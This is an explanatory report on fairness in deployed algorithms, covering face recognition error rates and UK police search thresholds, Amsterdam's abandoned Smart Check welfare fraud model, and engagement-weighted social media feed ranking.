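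The best products have improved a lot. In 2022 the French company Idemia announced near-identical false match rates across groups for one of its algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised a "Top Tier in Fairness" result in NIST's search test alongside its accuracy rankings. Public testing therefore seems to have given at least some companies a commercial reason to reduce the gaps. NIST also keeps its test photographs secret, so companies can't train on them as they could have with the photographs of parliamentarians.

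NIST recommends that customers who must use a product whose false positive rate differs between groups raise the threshold until the rate is acceptable for the group with the most false positives. This increases false negatives in every group. Grother also advises customers to avoid such products and to press the developer to fix them.

### When fairness becomes a score

Once companies compete on fairness, it matters how fairness is measured. NIST publishes the error rate for each group and summarises the rates in two ways. The first divides the highest rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The second is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality and which depends on the average gap between pairs of groups.

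The two can differ. Imagine two products tested on eight groups. The first has an error rate of 1 in 10,000 for seven groups and 4 in 10,000 for the eighth. The second has a rate of 1 in 10,000 for four groups and 4 in 10,000 for the other four.

| Measure (lower is fairer) | First product | Second product |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate divided by geometric mean | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Average gap between two groups, as a share of the mean rate | 55% | 69% |

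The second product scores better on the first measure, although it has high error rates for four groups instead of one. The first product, which leaves a single group much worse off than everyone else, scores better on the Gini coefficient. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners that found no single measure reliable. A fairness score is another summary, so a buyer also needs each group's error rate.

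NIST's groups are approximate. NIST has no detailed records of ethnicity, so it uses country of birth, and its search test does not separate people by age. A product could do well on all eight groups and still perform badly for elderly women in one of them, for example.

### Whether equal accuracy is the right goal

Some critics object to closing the accuracy gaps at all. If a government uses face recognition to track protesters or a persecuted minority, software that recognises everybody equally well will make this easier. Collecting more photographs of that minority could improve the training data and also put its members at greater risk.

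The usual reply is that inaccurate software protects very few people, because governments use it anyway. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2016 investigation which found that police face recognition networks included at least 117 million Americans, and that Black people were more likely than others to be the subject of a search. People wanted by the police may escape if the software misses them, but false positives harm people who have done nothing, and Grother's talk includes two men whom American police wrongly arrested after such matches. This is a good argument for repairing software already in use, but not for adopting it. Buolamwini and Gebru call for monitoring both how accurate face recognition is and how police use it.

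Equal error rates would not make the harm equal either, because the number of false matches also depends on who is in the database and whom the police search for. Suppose the software wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 innocent people from every group, and police run 20,000 searches on innocent people from one group and 5,000 on innocent people from another. The first group will have about 20 false matches and the second about 5. Retraining the software would not change this fourfold difference, which comes entirely from the number of searches.

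## Police face searches and the threshold that was lowered again

British police use face recognition software to search a national database of custody photographs. In September 2024 police chiefs learned from an audit that the software was more likely to suggest the wrong person when the picture showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. To reduce this bias, they raised the threshold for reporting a match, but they lowered it again the following month because searches were producing fewer possible suspects. The chiefs had the authority to act on the audit, but forces were judging the software by the number of leads it produced.

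### From a CCTV still to a suspect

The Police National Database holds about 19 million pictures of people whom police have detained, and forces search it about 25,000 times a month. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software describes how a search works:

1. Police have a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV, a phone or social media. This is the probe image.
2. The software returns the photographs in the database whose similarity scores are above the threshold, with the most similar first.
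3. A trained operator looks through these candidates and decides whether any of them shows the same person.
4. An investigating officer reviews the operator's choice and looks for other evidence before acting on it.

Police call this retrospective facial recognition because the picture already exists. Live facial recognition scans people as they walk past a camera. Official guidance treats the results of a retrospective search as intelligence, not evidence.

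A false positive harms someone in the database who looks like the person in the probe image, rather than the person in the probe image, who may be the real culprit. The person harmed may have done nothing wrong, either before or after police took their database photograph.

### What the laboratory measured

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the software, which is made by the German company Cognitec. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used pictures of 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. The laboratory searched for the volunteers in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, divided evenly between Asian, Black and White women and men. The database also contained a photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not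 in another 3,914, where any candidate the software returned was therefore wrong.

Without a threshold, the software ranked the right photograph first in all but three of the searches for people who were in the database. However, it also returns candidates when the person searched for isn't there. The table shows, for each threshold, how often the software found the right person and how often it returned at least one wrong candidate for someone who wasn't in the database.

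| Threshold | Right person found | False positives: everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

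At a threshold of 0.80, police who ran 1,000 searches for people who weren't in the database could expect this many to return a wrong candidate:

- 0.4 if the people were White
- 40 if they were Asian
- 55 if they were Black (4 for Black men and 99 for Black women)

The exact ratios are uncertain. The rate for White people seems to come from about one wrong result in 1,600 searches, and the test included only 60 Black women, so the true rate for Black women could plausibly be from 5% to 15%. But the differences in rates between White people and the other two groups, and between Black women and Black men, are much too large to be due to chance.

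The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates forces, refused to tell journalists which threshold police use. The Home Office said that at the "operational setting" the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software achieves this rate only at a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. So the 0.80 row, which news reports usually quote, may be the most favourable one that fits the Home Office's description.

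Real searches also use a database about 100 times as large as the laboratory's, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. If Black women make up 1% of the national database, as they did of the arrests in the laboratory's report, it would hold about 190,000 photographs of them, roughly six times as many as the test used. If each photograph adds a separate chance of a false match, the 9.9% false match rate at a threshold of 0.80 would rise to almost 50%. This estimate is probably too high, because some faces are much easier to confuse than others, but it shows why the test rates could be too low for real searches.

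The National Physical Laboratory also estimated who would come up as the top candidate if the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as the people they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, in searches for people who weren't in the database, Black women would be 9% of the top candidates and White men would be 29%, although White men make up 69% of arrests. The laboratory notes that the choice of whom to search for can affect the mix of top candidates more than bias in the algorithm does.

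### Why "93 percent" is not a probability

In 2024 police in Florida arrested an innocent man, Robert Dillon, after face recognition software reported a 93% match between him and a suspect. A similarity score measures only how similar a particular program rates two pictures, on a scale its developer chose, so the 93% should not be read as the probability that Dillon was the suspect.

Scores from different programs are not comparable, as the National Physical Laboratory warns. Some live police systems use a threshold of 0.6, according to POST, the British parliament's science and technology office. At that setting, the Metropolitan Police's live cameras had a false positive rate of 0.0003% in 2024–25. Cognitec's software, set to 0.70, returned a wrong candidate in about a third of the laboratory's searches for people who weren't in the database. Live cameras do a different job, but these results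 show that a threshold score means little without the error rates measured at that setting.

Even the error rates are not enough to tell an officer how likely a match is to be right. That also depends on how often the person in the picture is in the database at all:

P = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Here P is the chance that a search that returns a match has found the right person, π is the share of searches in which that person is in the database, t is the chance that the software finds them, and f is the false positive rate. Suppose police run 1,000 searches at a threshold of 0.80 and the right person is in the database for 50 of them:

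1. The software finds about 50 people correctly, whatever group they belong to.
2. If everyone in the pictures is White, the other 950 searches produce about 0.4 false matches, so 99% of the matches are right.
3. If everyone is a Black woman, the 950 searches produce about 94 false matches, so only 34% are right.

If half of the people searched for were in the database, 91% of the matches for Black women would be right. An officer who sees only the score can't tell what share of them are in the database.

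Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reports that the police inspectorate told forces to "fully exploit" face searches and to check images against the national database before closing an investigation. If the extra searches that result are mostly of people whom police have never detained, π will fall and a larger share of the matches will be wrong.

### A month with a higher threshold

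The Home Office had seen signs of the bias before 2024. After an upgrade to the search algorithm in 2021, its tests found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. The laboratory's review gave police chiefs a clearer warning in September 2024.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, use NPCC documents to describe what followed. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" was now giving them results of little use, and the council reversed the order the next month. The public learned about the bias only in December 2025, when the Home Office published the laboratory's report. The journalists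 revealed the reversal a week later.

Police chiefs wrote that the higher threshold had reduced bias by race, age and sex, and that it had badly damaged "operational effectiveness". But they measured effectiveness by counting searches that returned someone, so a search that returned only strangers counted as much as one that found the culprit.

### What the number of leads leaves out

A search is meant to identify the person in the picture, or to establish that they aren't in the database. The number of leads is a poor proxy for success because it rises with false positives and falls when the software correctly returns nothing.

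The fall from 56% to 14% means that 42 of every 100 searches lost all their candidates. Forces took this as a loss of useful leads. It could also have been mostly a removal of wrong ones, and a rough calculation shows how large that share might be. Suppose the council chose a threshold of 0.90 and real searches behaved as they did in the laboratory at that setting:

1. There would be almost no false positives, so nearly all of the 14% would be correct.
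2. The software finds 91.9% of people who are in the database at this setting, so the right person must have been there in 14 / 0.919 = 15% of searches.
3. The lower threshold would also have found nearly all of these people, but no others, since nobody else was there to find.
4. The remaining 41 of the 56 searches would have returned only wrong people.

On these assumptions, nearly three-quarters of the searches that forces counted as producing leads had found only strangers. If, at the opposite extreme, all 56 searches had found the right person, the higher threshold discarded three-quarters of the correct matches. The truth is probably somewhere in between. CCTV stills are often much worse than the laboratory's pictures, so correct matches in real cases get lower scores and a strict threshold misses more of them.

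Police could find out which explanation is closer to the truth by randomly sampling searches from before and after the change and checking how many candidates turned out to be the person in the picture. They would need records of what happened to each match, but inspectors later found that forces did not always log their searches, so they may not have been able to do this.

The count also depends on when someone makes it. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found 57 positive matches or leads from 3,813 searches that Police Scotland made of the same database, or 1.5%, compared with 56% in the NPCC's documents. Part of the difference may be that the Scottish figure counts leads after someone had reviewed the candidates. If so, a great many of the software's suggestions produce no match or lead.

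### The case for a lower threshold

The best reason for lowering the threshold is that the software doesn't make the final decision. If trained people reliably reject the wrong candidates, a false positive takes a few minutes of an operator's time, while a missed match may leave a rapist unidentified. The Home Office relies on this argument, and says the manual checks were in place long before the laboratory's report. The NPCC's documents recorded that, as of November 2025, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a search of the national database.

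A strict threshold has its own bias. At 0.90, the software found 99% of the Asian men in the laboratory's database but only 83% of the Black men. Missing a suspect is a different harm from accusing an innocent person, but it matters to the suspect's victims.

Pete Fussey, a criminologist who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights", and that false matches also waste police time. The lack of reported wrongful arrests isn't very reassuring, because nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. Several of the commissioners who oversee police forces said in a statement from their association, the APCC (2025), that the absence of known harm was due more to luck than design.

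I think the critics have the better argument, because the police had no figures on how well the manual check worked. The National Physical Laboratory tested only the algorithm. Without a similar test of operators and investigators, police chiefs could not know how many of the extra false positives those staff would fail to catch.

### When the officer agrees with the software

Two arrests show how the human check can fail. *Facial Recognition and Wrongful Arrest*, by rawveg, reports that police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer in Southampton, in January 2026. Two months earlier, the NPCC had noted that there were no reported wrongful arrests. Police suspected Choudhury of a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited, and held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said the investigating officer had compared the pictures and also thought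 they showed the same man.

Dillon lived in Fort Myers, about 300 miles from the restaurant in Jacksonville Beach where a man had tried to lure a child. After the software reported its 93% match, witnesses picked Dillon's picture from a set of photographs. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and he sued in 2026.

In both cases somebody checked the match, but by looking at the face again. The software had already searched a huge number of photographs for the one most like the suspect, so it isn't surprising that a person also saw a resemblance. A witness shown a few photographs has the same problem if the software chose the lookalike among them but not the others. These checks repeat the software's test and are likely to repeat its mistakes. Different evidence, such as where the man was at the time, would have been far more useful, and the distance in each case was a good reason to look for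 it.

The number of such arrests is unknown. The Washington Post had identified at least eight in the United States by January 2025, and others have become public since, including Dillon's. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) links to the case of a grandmother who spent six months in jail after a wrong match. These counts include only cases that a lawyer, journalist or court made public. Someone who pleads guilty to a minor offence, or whom police question and release, may never find out that they were identified by software.

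### What the inspectors found

When the Home Office published the test results in December 2025, it asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces used these searches. The inspectors reported on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators didn't know that a match was intelligence, not evidence. Some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it, and in a few cases officers relied on the software so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Some users searched with pictures that were blurred or contained several faces.

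The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. The people in those photographs can be falsely matched even though they should not be in the database.

These findings undermine the main defence of the lower threshold, which was that trained staff would catch the software's mistakes. The inspectors described cases but did not measure how often staff miss those mistakes. Ben Russell, the NPCC's lead on face recognition, welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities" and said police were committed to using it responsibly.

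According to CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. The rate was 56% before the council raised the threshold. The two figures may not cover exactly the same searches, but a rate as high as 74% suggests that police have not gone back to the stricter setting.

The data protection regulator, the ICO, has also found problems. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes an audit of retrospective searches at Leicestershire Police, and says that Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible bias. The ICO's full report in August covered five forces and concluded that compliance "remains inconsistent overall", as quoted by Local Government Lawyer. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial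 Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that compliance was weaker for retrospective searches than for live ones. Retrospective searches get less public attention because they don't involve a visible camera van in the street.

### A new algorithm with an adjustable threshold

The Home Office's main remedy is to replace the software. The version the laboratory tested was already old. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec's false match rate for its worst-affected group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% to 0.5% between a 2018 update and a 2024 version. A newer Cognitec version might therefore have removed some of the bias years earlier.

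The Home Office chose an algorithm from the French company Idemia instead. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested it with pictures from the same collection it had used to test Cognitec's. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test says the new algorithm has settings at which it is highly accurate and shows "no significant demographic variation in performance".

This is good news, but Cognitec's software also had settings at which its false positive rates did not differ significantly between groups. At a threshold of 0.90 it produced no false positives. At 0.85 it gave false matches in 1.2% of searches for Black women and none for White people, but the laboratory judged the differences too small to be statistically significant in a test of this size. A new algorithm is an improvement if it can find more of the right people at a fair setting, because police then have less reason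 to lower the threshold, although they still can.

The Home Office says it will base the recommended settings on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and will monitor the system in use. But it says police can consider later changes to the settings "as a matter of operational policy". If police again judge the results by the number of leads, they will have the same incentive to lower the threshold as in 2024.

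It is unclear whether police have switched to the new algorithm. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to test it in early 2026 and expected it to become operational that year. In November 2026 the inspectors still found that "the algorithm" was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. This suggests, but does not confirm, that forces were still using Cognitec's software during the inspection, and perhaps still are.

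### Who would control the threshold

Britain has no comprehensive law on police face recognition, and the inspectors said that this made it harder for forces to understand what they could lawfully do. On 4 November 2026 the government proposed one. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies that use the technology, and an independent oversight body with the power to monitor compliance and enforce standards. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government says that the technology helps police catch thousands of dangerous criminals a year and that the new safeguards are meant to ensure that they use it fairly.

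William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who currently oversees police use of biometrics, welcomed the plan. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he listed missing details, including who would decide whether a particular use of the technology was effective and acceptable, how national technical standards would emerge, and whether the new body would have enough money. The government intends to put the framework in its Police Reform Bill, so none of it is law yet.

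For searches of the national database, the most important detail is whether the new body could see the threshold and overrule the police if they lowered it. It would also need to know how many matches were correct. In 2024 the same people received both the laboratory's warning and the complaints about lost leads, and they reversed the correction without needing an outside body's approval.

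## A welfare fraud model that Amsterdam tested, adjusted and abandoned

British police kept using their face search software after a test had shown that it was biased, but officials in Amsterdam gave up Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation, after a trial on real applicants produced bad results. They had tested the model for bias and adjusted it before it affected anyone. An advisory council that included benefit recipients had already told them to stop. Its main objection, which no bias test could answer, was to using an algorithm for this purpose at all.

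The city had good reason to be careful. In 2019 it emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles for fraud in childcare benefits. Over six years, officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists working with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests and city staff ran them on the real data, as Lighthouse Reports explains in *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The journalists had to trust the totals they got back, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

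### What the model learned from

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city began designing the Smart Check model in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations.

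Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the model's purpose was to keep people out of debt, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible. Anyone who receives too much assistance has to pay it back. In one document, the city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save the city €2.4 million a year.

The label recorded whether an application had turned out to be "investigation-worthy", based on about 3,400 past investigations. An incorrect application can be an honest mistake, so the label doesn't measure fraud, and it measures debt only indirectly. The city also admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

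Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose a type of model that shows how much each input adds to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

Past investigations are a selective record because they cover only people someone already suspected. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that more than half of the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process. Nobody knew how many of the other 93% had made similar mistakes. If caseworkers had judged one group more harshly than another, the model would learn to do the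 same.

### Four ways to measure unfairness

The city compared the model's errors across groups, but there are several ways to do this. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
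| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appeared unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but to Dutch applicants on the last. In general, no model can equalise all four measures across groups that differ in how often their applications deserve investigation.

Amsterdam chose the second measure, the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, because officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This is a sensible aim, but a model can achieve it and still flag honest people in one group at a higher rate. The table implies that about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data had nothing to investigate, compared with 53% of the Dutch ones. If the city had cut the non-Dutch figure from 17.7% to 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 13.7 / 40.3 = 34% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate,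 against 26% of the Dutch ones.

### Reweighting the old cases

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

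The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before replacing people with software. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data. Reweighting multiplies each case's error in the loss by a weight, so that some cases count for more than others during training. A common method sets each weight to the number of cases there would be if the label had nothing to do with nationality, divided by the actual number. Here is an invented example with 100 past cases from each group:

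| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

After weighting, half of each group's cases are worth investigating, so an input that is useful only because it correlates with nationality no longer helps predict the label. Amsterdam's exact weights may have differed, but the city adjusted them in these directions.

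The researchers who corrected the hospital score changed the label itself, but reweighting leaves every label as it was. It can stop a model from learning that one group has more errors on file, but it can't show which recorded errors were real.

On the earlier applications, the corrected model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the team had corrected only for nationality, so the bias against men remained and the gap between parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

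Internal tests suggested that Smart Check was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did.

### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, this time with real consequences for the applicants. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction.

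| Screening | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, earlier applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | Roughly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women |

The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a group the city had not checked. The city had built the model to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but it flagged more, and its flags were right about as often as theirs.

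The city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account, saying that the model appeared to produce fewer false positives and perform better than the old method, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. But it gives no figures, while Lighthouse Reports worked from error counts that the city supplied. The comparison with caseworkers is still imperfect because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced their screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center's story, however, says that a person also reviewed each application.

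The city may have been right that the bias result was inconclusive. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. It would then have wrongly flagged 80 men and, at a 22% higher rate, 98 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The same percentage gap would be stronger evidence if there were more wrong flags.

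### Why the correction didn't last

The large number of flags is the easiest failure to explain. The model had learned from cases of which about half deserved investigation, so its scores were too high for ordinary applicants. A rough calculation shows how much this can matter if 7% of new applications deserve investigation:

1. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44, or 1.27.
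2. The overall odds were about 1 in the training data, but are 7 to 93, or 0.075, among new applicants.
3. The corrected odds are 1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096, which is a probability of about 9%.

An application that barely passed the threshold would then have about a 9% chance of deserving investigation, instead of 56%. Lighthouse Reports says the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

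The reversed bias is harder to explain. Reweighting balances the groups only for a particular set of past cases. Some inputs raise the scores of Dutch people and others raise the scores of migrants, and the weights make these effects roughly cancel. If new Dutch applicants differ from the Dutch people whom caseworkers used to investigate, the effects may no longer cancel. The team also seems to have checked the corrected model on the same applications that had revealed the bias, so the check could only show that the correction worked for those applicants.

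The measurement may also have been biased. A flag counted as wrong if staff found nothing worth investigating. If staff were quicker to find fault with migrants' applications, fewer of the flags on migrants would count as wrong, and the model would look biased against Dutch people. There is no direct evidence that this happened in the pilot, but Dutch enforcement records give reason for concern. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that an internal analysis at the UWV, a national benefits agency, found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly.

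Random checks would help with both problems, because they would include people whom neither caseworkers nor the model suspected. According to Gemeente Amsterdam's 2024 letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the city planned to add random checks to its ordinary enforcement to find out whether bias played a role. If 3% of applications contain a serious problem, though, staff who check 1,000 at random will find about 30 of them and examine about 970 people needlessly. Staff would still have to judge each case, so the checks would need consistent rules or reviewers who didn't know the applicant's background.

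### What benefit recipients objected to

The city presented Smart Check to its Participation Council in late 2021. The council advised the city on welfare and had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member.

Some of the council's objections were about errors. It said that treating a person's age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory, and the developers removed age and reduced the number of inputs. This useful feedback came before the first bias tests.

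Other objections were about the purpose. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens without enough transparency or democratic control. The city took more care to show that it used the data responsibly and later published its register entry, but it went ahead with the pilot. It didn't tell the elected city council about the pilot until March 2023, after years of development.

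Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that any version would have won the Participation Council's support, and thought there was "too much emotion" in the group. He was probably right that the council would never have agreed, but emotion need not be the reason, since someone who rejects a system's purpose has no reason to approve a more accurate version. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project, while the council, which represented the people under investigation, could only give advice.

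*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) makes the general argument that mathematics alone cannot settle what counts as safe or ethical behaviour by an AI system, because people also disagree about the politics of its development and the setting in which it will operate. It concludes that developers need ways for affected people to object, and should treat deliberation as part of the goal of safety work. In Amsterdam, even choosing among the four fairness measures meant deciding whose burden mattered most. The Participation Council wanted to discuss the prior question of whether the city should score applicants at all.

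In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a legal ban on risk profiling by governments and said that public bodies should stop using such systems in the meantime (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026).

### Whether stopping was a success

In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. De Koning had wanted roughly another year to improve the model.

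The case can count as a success for testing. The developers knew that the project would end if they couldn't correct the bias, and the city stopped it after a short pilot instead of after years of false accusations. The city estimated the project's cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

De Zwart thinks the city applied every recommended safeguard to what was "fundamentally a bad idea". Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, noted that the money could have paid for other things, such as more staff to contact people in person. Groot Wassink stopped the pilot over possible discrimination, so the outcome doesn't refute this view. If the model had passed its bias test, the city would probably have carried on, even though the Participation Council's main objections would still have applied.

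Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that when the city stopped the model, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own tests had found to be biased. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing system discriminated and added that the council had always said so. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

The critics are right that the city should have settled the purpose first. If it wanted to keep people out of debt, it could also change what happens after a mistake. The 2024 letter describes shorter repayment periods for unintentional debts and plans for lower fines, although national law limits what a city can do. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

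A model used to help people can still put them at risk. Since 2022 the national benefits office has used a model to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, and has offered them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, and the model had identified most of them, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). But the Netherlands Court of Audit warned in 2025 that staff who look for abuse could also read the advisers' notes, so parents who accepted help might be giving evidence against themselves.

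## Social media feeds ranked by predicted engagement

Social media users give feedback whenever they use their feeds, whereas welfare applicants in Amsterdam had little say over the model that scored them. Companies record what people watch, like and share, and use these records directly to rank the next posts. There is an enormous amount of this feedback, but it shows what people react to, which may differ from what they want to see.

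### From predicted actions to a ranked feed

In January 2026 X, formerly Twitter, published the code for its feed, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Notes that X publishes with the code explain the method. The company gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from elsewhere on the site. A model predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways, and the post's score is a weighted combination of these probabilities:

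score = Σ wₖ · pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability that the user takes action k, such as liking the post or replying to it, and wₖ is the weight of that action. The posts with the highest scores generally come first.

The weights given to different kinds of engagement can differ greatly. According to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, a document that Twitter released in 2023 counted a retweet as much as two likes, and a reply that the tweet's author answered as much as 75 retweets.

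Suppose a company is ranking two posts for one user: a friend's holiday photograph and an article about a politician she dislikes. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are similar to ones Facebook has used.

| Action | Weight | Photograph | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 4% |
| Angry reaction | 5 | 0% | 6% |
| Comment | 15 | 1% | 1% |

1. The photograph scores 0.20 + 0 + 0.15 = 0.35.
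2. The article scores 0.04 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.49, so it comes first.
3. If the company cuts the weight of an angry reaction to 0, the article scores only 0.19 and the photograph comes first.

The predictions are the same in both cases, but the order flips when the angry reaction's weight is about 2.7. Whether the right weight is higher or lower than that depends on what the feed is supposed to achieve, so more data about the user's clicks can't determine it.

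### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe the change in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, using internal documents seen by the Wall Street Journal. The stated goal was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with others, and said he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall.

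The documents also gave a business reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

Facebook measured success in points. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. The company then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

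According to a CNN report carried by KVIA, Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful, and used the answers to adjust its ranking weights. People said that whom they interacted with mattered more than the type of interaction. But a survey like this covers the comments people already get, so it can't show what publishers will write once comments bring them a bigger audience.

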